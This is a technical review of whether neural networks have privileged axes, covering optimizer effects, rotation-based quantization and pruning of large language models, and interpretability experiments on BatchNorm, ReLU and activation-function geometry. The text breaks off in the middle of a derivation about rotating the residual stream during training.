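Two networks that agree on every input may give different outputs after one training step, because the optimizer acts on their weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, gives a minimal example in which a model with two weights computes the product $ab$, and training pushes that product towards zero. The starting points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a product of 1. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. With steps of 0.01, the first model's product falls to 0.980 and the second's to 0.899.

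Kim tested the same effect in a language model with 124 million parameters by scaling some matrices up and their partners down in the middle of training. The edit barely changed the loss when training restarted, but the final perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than without it. Rebalancing the pairs removed nearly all of this increase. Kim rescaled the matrices rather than rotating them, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a rotation.

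Whether a rotated network stays equivalent to the original during training depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, rotated weights $R^{\top}W$ have the gradient $R^{\top}G$, where $G$ is the original gradient, so the update rotates along with the weights and the two networks remain equivalent. Adam does not preserve this equivalence. For example, if two weights have the gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step is the same size in both, or (1, 1) in units of the step size. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (4.95, 0.71) and Adam again steps by (1, 1), which is (0, 1.41) in the original axes. The direction of the step has changed although the function and its gradient have not. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove a version of this for LoRA, a method that adjusts a model by training two thin matrices whose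 product is added to a frozen weight matrix. They show that gradient descent preserves equivalence under every rotation of the small space between the two matrices, while Adam preserves it only under signed permutations.

A foldable gain also leaves its mark on training, even under plain gradient descent. Let $w_i$ be the row of $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads coordinate $i$. The network uses only the product $\gamma_iw_i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to that product and $\eta$ is the step size, a small step on both factors changes the product by

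$$-\eta\,\big(\gamma_i^2\,g_i+(g_i\cdot w_i)\,w_i\big)$$

A network with the gain already folded in would change it by $-\eta\,g_i$. The first term means that coordinates with large gains learn faster: a gain of 3 multiplies that part of the update by 9. The gain thus gives the native axes a role while the network is learning, even though it gives them none in the finished function. (For the centring step, Jiang and colleagues avoid any such difference by letting the optimizer update the original matrices and recentring them before each use.)

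### The layers compared

The table covers exact equality of the computed function and leaves training dynamics aside. "Unequal gains" means gains that all differ in size.

| Layer | Changes of basis it allows | Directions it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | Any invertible map | None |
| RMSNorm, pre-norm, gain folded | Rotations and one overall scale | None |
| LayerNorm, pre-norm, only the gain folded | Rotations that keep the all-ones line, and any change along that line | The all-ones direction |
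| LayerNorm, pre-norm, gain and centring folded | Rotations and one overall scale | None |
| RMSNorm, post-norm or on block outputs, unequal gains | Reordering and sign flips | Every native axis |
| LayerNorm, post-norm, unequal gains | Reordering and one common sign | Every native axis and the all-ones direction |
| QK-norm with unequal gains, rotary embedding left aside | Reordering and sign flips inside the head | The head's axes, not the stream's |
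| BatchNorm in training | Reordering and rescaling of each channel | Every channel |
| BatchNorm in use | Any invertible map, after folding | None |
| Symmetric whitening in training | Rotations and one overall scale | None |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling of each neuron | Every neuron |
| DynamicTanh | Reordering, sign flips and one overall scale | Every native axis |

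## Rotating trained language models without changing their output

Since 2024, engineers have rotated the residual streams of trained models with as many as 405 billion parameters. They do this to make the models more efficient to run, but it also tests the rotation argument on real networks.

### The procedure

*QuaRot* gives a typical recipe for a pre-norm model. We first fold every gain into the matrices that follow it (in a LayerNorm model, the centring step moves into the weights too). Then we choose an orthogonal matrix $R$ of the same size as the stream. The key matrix $W_k$, for example, becomes

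$$W_k\;\to\;R^{\top}\,\Gamma\,W_k$$

where $\Gamma$ holds the gains of the preceding normalization. The other matrices that read the stream change in the same way, and we multiply those that write to it by $R$ on their other side. Finally, we run the old and new models on the same text and check that their scores agree up to rounding error. Editing Llama-2 70B like this took five minutes on one GPU.

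Rounding error needs some care. Ashkboos and colleagues computed the rotations for SliceGPT in double precision because single precision changed the final accuracy.

There are several ways to choose $R$. One is to fill a matrix with random numbers and orthogonalize it. Another is to use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, $1/\sqrt d$, and differ only in sign. When $d$ is a power of two, we can build one by repeated doubling:

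$$H_1=(1),\qquad H_{2n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}H_n&H_n\\H_n&-H_n\end{pmatrix}$$

A Hadamard matrix spreads each coordinate evenly over all the new ones, and a computer can apply it quickly, without a full matrix multiplication. Combining the matrix with random sign flips produces a large family of rotations.

### Deleting directions

SliceGPT uses rotations to make a model smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues first convert LayerNorm models such as OPT to RMSNorm form. They then run sample text through the model and find the principal components of the residual stream, which are perpendicular directions sorted from most to least by how much of the activations' squared length lies along them. They rotate the stream so that these directions become its axes, then delete the last axes together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Only the deletion changes the model's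 output, which then approximates the original.

The original plan for SliceGPT was to use one rotation for the whole model, but the important directions differed from block to block. SliceGPT therefore needs a separate rotation for each block and extra matrices on the skip path.

Deleting 25% of the directions raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2 70B. On a set of question-answering and reasoning tasks, OPT 66B kept 99% of its accuracy and Llama-2 70B kept 96%. Perplexity rose more in small models, going from 27.64 to 37.74 for OPT 125M.

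Ashkboos and colleagues also planned to compare SliceGPT with the simpler method of deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm, but perplexity rose into the thousands after just a few deletions. This suggests that the dispensable parts of the stream don't line up with single native coordinates, although a small norm is only a crude sign that a coordinate is dispensable. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) generalizes SliceGPT by searching for rotations that let the weight matrices take some compact form.

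### Why spreading out an outlier helps

Most of the other work on rotation concerns quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. A common scheme divides the largest absolute value in a vector by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every coordinate to a whole number of steps. One very large coordinate therefore makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

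With a step of 3, the vector (21, 1, −1, 1) rounds to (21, 0, 0, 0), and the three small entries are lost. The 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix turns the original vector into (11, 9, 11, 11), which has the same length. The step is now 11/7, or about 1.57, and rounding gives (11, 9.43, 11, 11). Rotating this back gives about (21.2, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8). The large entry is now slightly off, but the small ones are no longer rounded to zero.

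In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Llama-2 7B. The kurtosis of the normalized activations entering the attention and MLP blocks exceeded 200 in many layers. After a random rotation, it was about 3, the Gaussian value, in every layer.

### Random Hadamard rotations

*QuaRot* applies a random Hadamard rotation to the stream, then quantizes the weights, the activations and the cache of keys and values that attention keeps for earlier tokens. With all three quantized to 8 bits by simple rounding, Llama-2 70B had a perplexity of 3.33, compared with 3.32 for the original model, and an average accuracy on six tasks of 77.17%, compared with 77.07%. These runs change the numerical precision as well as the basis, so they don't test the rotation alone. But the scores would hardly have stayed this close if the rotation had noticeably altered the function.

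At 4 bits the losses are larger. The perplexity of Llama-2 7B rose from 5.47 to 6.10, and its accuracy fell from 69.82% to 65.64%. Two earlier methods that don't rotate, SmoothQuant and OmniQuant, resulted in higher perplexities on this model, 83.12 and 14.26. Llama-3 was harder to compress, and the accuracy of its 70B model fell from 79.94% to 69.21%.

Random orthogonal matrices gave a perplexity of 7.45 on Llama-2 7B, which was worse than Hadamard matrices. Neither type of rotation changes the model's output at full precision, so the difference must come from the rounding.

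### Choosing a better rotation

Liu and colleagues rotated Llama-2 7B in 100 random ways and quantized each version to 4 bits. The best version scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst on a set of reasoning tasks. Scores varied less with random Hadamard matrices, but still by up to 6 points.

SpinQuant therefore learns the rotation. It freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the rotation matrices, by gradient descent on the quantized network's loss, using a method that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step. Because the weights are frozen, this training cannot change what the full-precision model computes. For Llama-2 7B with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, SpinQuant's accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 66.9% for the original model and 37.1% for simple rounding without rotation.

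Xiang and Zhang found that Hadamard matrices beat other random rotations because they reduce rounding error more on tokens with massive activations. These are extreme values that appear in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often less than one token in a thousand. On ordinary tokens, the two kinds of rotation reduced the error about equally. When Xiang and Zhang kept the tokens with massive activations at 16 bits and quantized everything else in Llama-3 8B to 4 bits, the two performed almost identically: perplexity fell from 10.54 to 7.83 with random orthogonal matrices and from 8.20 to 7.82 with Hadamard matrices.

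A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a vector has one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 zeros. Without rotation it rounds exactly, since 1,000 is seven steps. A Hadamard rotation makes every entry plus or minus 15.6, which also rounds exactly. A random orthogonal matrix gives entries that follow a bell curve, with the largest near 60. Most fall between two steps, and the total error is roughly 15% of the vector's length. Real massive activations are less simple, and Xiang and Zhang found that Hadamard rotations reduced the error on such tokens only slightly.

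The method, DFRot, starts from a Hadamard matrix and improves it by alternately rounding the rotated activations and finding the rotation that brings the unrounded activations closest to the rounded ones. The second step gives the rare tokens extra weight. DFRot needs only a single text sample.

### Where the results stand

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 with 4-bit weights, activations and cache. OSTQuant, a 2025 method by Hu and colleagues, learns scale factors as well as rotations.

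| Method and source of the figures | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 5.47 | 3.32 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| QuaRot, from *QuaRot* | 6.10 | 3.79 | 8.16 | 6.66 |
| SpinQuant, from Liu and colleagues | 5.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| DFRot, from Xiang and Zhang | 6.25 | 4.02 | 7.91 | 5.03 |
| OSTQuant, from Xiang and Zhang | 5.91 | 3.59 | 7.29 | 4.01 |

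Small differences between rows mean little because each group used its own quantization settings. For example, the QuaRot paper reports 6.66 for QuaRot on Llama-3 70B, while Xiang and Zhang report 6.02 and Liu and colleagues report 20.2.

Some work from 2026 aims to make learning the rotation faster. *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) learns it from a few hundred activation vectors instead of the millions used by the earlier method DartQuant, because only vectors at the outer edge of the data can produce the largest coordinate, whichever way we rotate the axes. On Llama-3 70B this took 12 minutes instead of DartQuant's 111 and gave a perplexity of 5.63 instead of 7.55. That is still higher than the OSTQuant figure in the table, so the main advance is in speed. Makni and colleagues also quantized the weights and activations of Llama-3.1 405B to 4 bits, with a perplexity of 2.97,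 compared with 3.48 for QuaRot combined with a newer weight-rounding method.

*PrismQuant* comes closest to the original model's accuracy. On Llama-3.1 70B at 4 bits, it averaged 72.46% on a set of tasks, 0.22 points below full precision. It uses a format in which each group of coordinates, for example 128 of them, has its own scale and offset. The offset changes which rotation is best, because large entries are no longer a problem if they are similar. In the toy vector (11, 9, 11, 11), an offset of 9 leaves only the values 2, 0, 2 and 2 to encode. PrismQuant rotates the strongest directions of the activations into levels shared across each group, which the offset can absorb. In Llama-3.2 3B, this reduced the squared rounding error at the inputs of the MLP output matrices by about 40% compared with a Hadamard rotation.

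PrismQuant's results also show that smaller outliers do not always mean better quantization, so we can't use the accuracy gained from a rotation to measure how privileged the native basis was.

### A translation model on a simulated chip

*Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) is an unusually clear example of rotation because the hardware left no other way to deal with outliers. The chip design, tested in simulation, does 8-bit arithmetic with a single scale for a whole block of activations. Shashank used it to run T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model that translates English into French, German and Romanian.

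Without a rotation, the output was garbage. In a middle layer of the encoder, which processes the English sentence, the largest coordinate of the residual stream reached about 9,531, while the median coordinate peaked at 72. An 8-bit scale that covers 9,531 has steps of 9,531/127, or about 75, so a typical coordinate never reached one full step.

A random Hadamard rotation, folded into the weights beforehand, raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the quantized residual stream from about 24 to 36 decibels at every encoder layer. This reduced the power of the rounding noise from about 1/250 to 1/4,000 of the signal's power, roughly the same gain as adding two bits. Noise at 1/250 of the signal's power can still be large relative to the ordinary coordinates, because the outliers supply most of the signal's power while the noise falls on every coordinate.

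The rotation required no changes to the chip. With it, the chip translated ten proverbs, and five of the translations matched the full-precision model's token for token. Shashank counts the other five as valid alternatives, differing by an apostrophe or a word.

### The rotation stops at the MLP neurons

Each MLP block undoes the rotation before its activation function acts, so every neuron keeps its value. Rotating the residual stream therefore leaves any outliers among the neurons unchanged.

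*QuaRot* deals with these outliers by applying a second Hadamard rotation inside the MLP, between the activation function and the output matrix. The output matrix can absorb the inverse, but the activation function prevents any earlier matrix from absorbing the rotation itself. The model therefore has to compute the rotation for every token, which added at most 7% to the layer's running time in QuaRot's tests.

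Liu and colleagues quantized the weights and activations of Llama-2 7B to 4 bits and kept the key-value cache at 16 bits. With only the rotations that fold into the weights, the model's accuracy was 57.0%. Adding the Hadamard rotation inside the MLPs raised it to 64.1%, close to the original model's 66.9%.

Attention allows more rotations to be folded into the weights. Makni and colleagues distinguish the global rotation of the residual stream from local rotations inside a single layer. A local rotation of a head's values can be folded completely into the weights. In models with rotary position embedding, keys and queries need a rotation at run time because the embedding is applied between the weights and the dot product.

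### What a rotated model tells us about the original axes

These experiments confirm that the function of a trained pre-norm model does not depend on the axes of its residual stream, but they are also evidence that training made those axes statistically privileged. If the activations had been distributed the same way in all directions, a random rotation would have left the kurtosis and the typical rounding error roughly unchanged. In Llama-2 7B and T5-small, rotation sharply reduced both the outliers and the error.

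The experiments do not test for semantic privilege, that is, whether individual coordinates have clear meanings. Suppose one coordinate of the original stream responds only to French text. After the rotation, a direction not aligned with any single coordinate carries the same information, and the model's predictions are exactly the same. Perplexity and accuracy would therefore be unchanged whether or not the original coordinate had a clear meaning.

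For the same reason, anyone looking for meaningful coordinates should check whether the model has already been rotated. The published *PrismQuant* models, for example, have the rotation built into their weights, so each coordinate of their residual streams is a mixture of the original coordinates.

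## Batch normalization and single units in image networks

Rotating a layer can change what its individual units respond to without changing the network's predictions. Researchers tested for this in image classifiers years before engineers rotated large language models. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many units in a trained network matched a concept people can name, then rotated the layer and counted again. The count fell sharply, so the original units were semantically privileged. But the count also fell, without any rotation, when they trained the network with BatchNorm. This is puzzling because BatchNorm normalizes each channel separately during training, which we might expect to tie features more closely to the channels.

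### Scoring units against labelled concepts

To score units, Bau and colleagues needed pictures with known contents, so they merged five labelled image collections into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and most of the labels mark individual pixels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg has the labels "black", "cat" and "leg".

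A convolutional unit $k$ produces a grid of activations for every image. Bau and colleagues find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarge each grid to the size of its image $x$ and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where the activation is above $T_k$. Then they compare it with the region $L_c(x)$ labelled with concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

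This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, it keeps only the label with the highest ratio. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so three dog detectors count once.

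The threshold is lenient. If a unit and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, so a polysemantic unit can easily pass. Other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks. Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the automatic labels, but only for units that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

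### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units were as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, a rotation should change which concepts appear in a layer but not how many. Bau and colleagues later tested this on an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of places. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the layer's output $f(x)$ and scored each coordinate of $Qf(x)$ as if it were a unit.

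The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (For example, applying $Q^{1/2}$ twice gives $Q$.) They found fewer detectors as they rotated further.

The rotated layer still contains all the information, because the next layer can begin by applying $Q^{\top}$. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network can learn to do this. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, rotated their output and trained new upper layers on it. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the upper layers without a rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

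These networks have ReLUs but no BatchNorm, so units can be semantically privileged without BatchNorm. The privilege is a matter of degree, since the rotated conv5 layer still had a fifth as many unique detectors as the original.

### Fewer detectors with BatchNorm

Bau and colleagues then trained a variant of the places network with BatchNorm at all five convolutional layers. It was 50.5% accurate, compared with about 50.0% for three runs of the ordinary network, but had markedly fewer detectors. The ordinary runs started from different random weights and had similar numbers of detectors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although there was only one BatchNorm variant.

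The rescaling itself can't explain the drop. The score depends only on which positions are in a unit's top 0.5%, and after training, BatchNorm's fixed multiplication and addition don't change which positions those are, as long as the multiplier is positive. The network with BatchNorm must therefore have learned different features or distributed them differently among its units.

Bau and colleagues' intuition is that this happens because BatchNorm "whitens" the activations, which evens out their scales and lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. This might affect the units much as a random rotation would.

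This explanation doesn't fit the algebra very well. BatchNorm equalizes the channels' variances but leaves their correlations in place, so unlike symmetric whitening, it is not rotation-equivariant. Even full whitening would not make the choice of axes arbitrary, because the ReLU that follows acts on each channel separately.

The intuition could still be right about learning, even though it is wrong about which networks are equivalent. With more even scales, gradient descent might move features between channels more readily. Testing this would require following individual units through training with and without BatchNorm. Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed six units in AlexNet and saw some of them change the concept they detected. One detected roads before it detected cars. This AlexNet did not use BatchNorm, so some drift happens without it too.

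An experiment by Godfrey and colleagues makes it unlikely that BatchNorm leaves the axes at arbitrary angles. They trained many copies of a small five-layer network with BatchNorm on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The copies reached about 91% accuracy. The researchers then connected the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling of the channels in between. At all but one of the layers they tried, the combined network had accuracy within 10 percentage points of the originals'. If each copy had its own random rotation, reordering and rescaling the channels could not have matched them this well.

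The match is only partial, since an unrestricted linear map between the copies recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues did not run the same test on copies without BatchNorm, so we can't tell from this result whether BatchNorm weakens the agreement.

### Deleting single units

Another way to study a unit is to delete it and see what the network gets wrong. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues did this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) and found that networks that generalize well rely less on single directions. They also found that BatchNorm discourages this reliance, partly by making units less selective for particular classes. Highly selective units were no more important for overall accuracy than other units, and the paper questioned whether we can learn much about a network by studying them.

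Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. One conv5 unit in their AlexNet responds to beds. Deleting it lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in that layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while deleting random units had a negligible effect.

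They also compared deleting units with deleting random directions. To delete a random direction, they rotated the layer, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than deleting a unit, both in AlexNet and in ResNet18, a network that normally includes BatchNorm. So units can still matter more to a single class than random directions do in a network with BatchNorm.

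BatchNorm seems to reduce how much each unit matters. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues added it to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but deleting a unit lowered accuracy less on the worst-affected class. They describe this as less class-specific information in each unit. The result agrees with the fall in detectors, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because both papers add BatchNorm to an AlexNet trained on places and they share three authors.

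Low reliance on a unit is also different from low interpretability. Suppose ten units respond only to beds, and the classifier adds up their outputs. Deleting one removes a tenth of the signal, so accuracy on bedrooms may hardly change, but all ten units are easy to interpret. A unit that responds to both beds and waterfalls is harder to interpret, but deleting it could badly reduce accuracy on two classes. The ten bed units also count as only one unique detector. A network that spreads each concept over several similar units could therefore rely less on each unit and have fewer unique detectors, without any of its units becoming harder to understand.

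Dropout shows that spreading can happen without any rotation. It sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues dropped half of the conv5 channels in each training batch, deleting a conv5 unit did far less damage to any class, and the layer had many fewer interpretable units. Units in the layer below became more important, apparently to compensate, and accuracy fell by 2%. Dropout acts on channels one at a time, as BatchNorm does, so an operation that singles out the native axes during training can still make individual units less interpretable.

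### Removing the activation function

If BatchNorm doesn't explain why units match concepts, ReLU is the obvious alternative. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to a running sum, as in a transformer, and then applies a ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without this final ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function at this point.

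In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased, as in AlexNet. The share stayed the same in the version without the final ReLU and rose in ConvNeXt, so in those two networks the native axes of the running sum had no advantage over rotated ones.

The normalization layers matter for interpreting this result. A standard ResNet-50 applies BatchNorm after every convolution, including the last one in each block. Godfrey and colleagues describe removing only the ReLU, so their modified network presumably still computed

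$$x\;\to\;x+\mathrm{BatchNorm}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(\dots)\big)$$

where the standard network would apply a ReLU to the whole sum. ConvNeXt normally uses LayerNorm. If the modified ResNet-50 did keep its BatchNorm layers, they treated each channel separately throughout training, right before the addition, and the channels still ended up no more interpretable than random directions. This is the closest thing we have to a test of BatchNorm alone, and it suggests that BatchNorm is not enough to make single units meaningful.

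The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so rotation had less scope to reduce the number. This could explain the flat result but not the rise in ConvNeXt. Godfrey and colleagues also trained the modified network themselves but downloaded the other two, so the training differed. Inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50, where ReLUs remain, the share of interpretable units also rose with rotation. They call this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that ReLU always aligns features with units.

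### Moving the activation function's axes

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) moved the preferred axes instead of removing them. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Their activation functions acted along chosen directions instead of the native axes. In one 24-neuron network, for example, tanh acted along 48 directions, few of which would coincide with a native axis. To rule out other causes, Bird used no normalization and trained using gradient descent with momentum, which does not favour any axes.

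Bird tests whether activations cluster along certain directions by choosing two of those directions, rotating a cone through the plane that contains both, and recording the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. The cone typically extends about 26 degrees to each side of its axis. If the activations cluster along the chosen directions, the fraction peaks whenever the cone points along one of them.

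The peaks appeared at the activation function's directions only after training. Sweeps based on the native axes or on random directions produced almost no signal. The clustering was uneven across planes. During a sweep, the fraction changed by about 90 percentage points in some planes but hardly at all in many others.

This is causal evidence of statistical privilege, because the clusters followed the activation function when Bird moved it. The evidence that these directions are meaningful is weaker. In an autoencoder trained on CIFAR pictures, one direction separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as a response to sky and water. Several other directions responded in almost the same way, which is a real example of the duplication described earlier. But Bird picked these examples by hand and chose their labels subjectively, and some directions showed no difference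 between classes.

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, went on to compare ordinary tanh with a rotation-equivariant version:

$$f(x)=\tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

This function shortens a vector but keeps its direction. It matches ordinary tanh only on vectors that lie along a native axis. For (1, 1), ordinary tanh gives (0.76, 0.76) and the rotation-equivariant version gives (0.63, 0.63). Activations tended to gather in separate clusters around the axes with ordinary tanh, but to stay spread out with the rotation-equivariant version. Preliminary results also linked clustering to larger reconstruction errors, so aligning activations with the axes may make reconstruction worse.

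With isotropic activation functions, what counts as a neuron depends on the choice of coordinates. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) shows that we can rotate the layers on both sides of a weight matrix until the matrix is diagonal. Each neuron then connects to just one neuron in the next layer, and the network still computes the same function. This would not work with an elementwise activation function.

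Bird's autoencoders show that an activation function can align activations without any normalization layer. They don't show what happens when both are present. Bird expects normalization layers and optimizers to have their own preferred directions, which could reinforce or disturb those of the activation function.

### Tying axes to chosen concepts

Bau and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to keep the benefits of BatchNorm without the loss of interpretability. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) proposed one in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They replace a BatchNorm layer with

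$$y=(x-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,Q$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations and $Q$ is a rotation. The first part is symmetric whitening, which leaves the channels uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Any rotation of such channels is also white, because $Q^{\top}IQ=I$, so whitening leaves us free to choose $Q$.

Chen and colleagues use this freedom to give the axes a meaning. They assign each of a few concepts to an axis, collect example images of it, and adjust $Q$ so that the examples strongly activate that axis. For instance, if the first axis stands for beds, pictures of beds should have a large first coordinate. They alternate these adjustments with ordinary training of the classifier and report no loss of accuracy.

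Bau and colleagues attributed the units' lower interpretability to the freedom to rotate. Here that freedom makes the units more interpretable, because the training objective specifies which rotation to use. The axes get their meaning from the labelled examples rather than from the whitening.

### Axes shared between networks and brains

Axes can also be special without anyone naming them, if independently trained systems arrive at the same ones. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) compared networks that started from different random weights. Their score pairs units from two networks, even if the layers differ in size, and is high only if the paired units respond similarly to images. They gradually rotated one network, using $Q^\alpha$ as in Network Dissection, and recomputed the score at each step. If the axes were arbitrary, the native ones should match no better than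 the rotated ones. Khosla and Williams concluded that the axes were not arbitrary. They also used the score to compare networks with brain regions.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this to recordings from several brain systems. They found that the axes were consistent across people, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The networks had no built-in knowledge of categories that matter to people, such as faces or food, so biological importance can't fully explain the shared axes. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

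Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether privileged axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, requiring some to match the axes of a reference network in a given layer and others to avoid them. The networks that matched were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to activation functions, which make some axes more useful than others.

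The matching score depends on what a layer represents as well as on its axes, so another possible explanation is that the networks avoided matching the reference layer by representing less useful information. A better control would be to train some networks to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer, which contains the same information along different axes.

The task may also contribute. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues mathematically that the constraints of a hard task can force different systems to adopt the same axes, so that good performance alone is enough to align their units. This would help explain why brains and image networks converge, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the task and how much from the elementwise functions that both have in some form.

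### What BatchNorm contributes

BatchNorm doesn't seem to be what makes single units interpretable. AlexNet has interpretable units without it, and Godfrey and colleagues' modified ResNet-50 shows no sign that BatchNorm alone creates them. It is less clear whether BatchNorm generally makes units less interpretable, because the direct evidence comes from one architecture, AlexNet, trained on pictures of places.

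Comparisons between architectures seem to suggest the opposite, but they are weak evidence about BatchNorm because the networks also differ in depth and in the number of units per layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet use BatchNorm, and the original versions of the other three do not. However, tripling the units in AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 also produced many more unique detectors, and VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units.

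Even the AlexNet comparison may not isolate BatchNorm's effect on the axes, because BatchNorm also speeds up training. In the ordinary network, object and part detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps, and two networks with the same accuracy could be at different stages of developing them.

A cleaner experiment would train four versions of one network, with and without BatchNorm and with either an elementwise or a rotation-equivariant activation function, then rotate the same layer in each. If BatchNorm privileges single units by itself, the version with BatchNorm and the rotation-equivariant function should lose detectors when that layer is rotated.

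## Training experiments that vary the normalization layer and the optimizer

In a pre-norm model, the architecture does not favour any of the residual stream's axes. Trained models still have unusually large values on a few axes, so something in the training process must cause these outliers. To find the cause, researchers have changed the normalization layer or the optimizer, retrained the model and measured the outliers again.

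### One gain for the whole layer

Elhage and colleagues began with a 200-million-parameter language model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value exceeded 6 anywhere in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This criterion is loose, since a single token can meet it, but other thresholds gave similar results. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, and the number grew with depth. A fixed random rotation of the same activations reduced their kurtosis to almost exactly 3, the Gaussian value, so the heavy tails were specific to the native axes.

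LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers because it has a separate gain for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a single-gain RMSNorm, which works the same way in any rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, but its activations had tails at least as heavy. So outliers can form without any axis dependence in the normalization layer. The result doesn't rule out that separate gains contribute to outliers when they are present, or that normalization has other effects.

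Rounding error was another possible cause of the privileged basis. Computers store activations with 16 or 32 bits, so adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a network might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the finished single-gain model. The rotation raised the loss slightly on average, but by far less than the loss varies between random seeds. The finished model's precision therefore didn't depend on its axes, although rounding could still have mattered during training, when gradients were shaping the weights.

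### Rotating the stream during training

Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every block multiplies the stream $x$ by the same rotation $R$ before reading it and multiplies its output by $R^{\top}$ before adding it back. In the second, every read and every write uses a different rotation. Both models learned as well as the baseline and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream.

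In the shared-rotation model, the outliers had moved. Measured after the rotation, just before the MLP's input matrix, the activations had tails about as heavy as the baseline's. A short calculation shows why. Writing $y=xR$ for what the blocks read, we have

$$x\to x+\mathrm{Block}(N(xR))\,R^{\top}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad y\to y+\mathrm{Block}(N(y))$$

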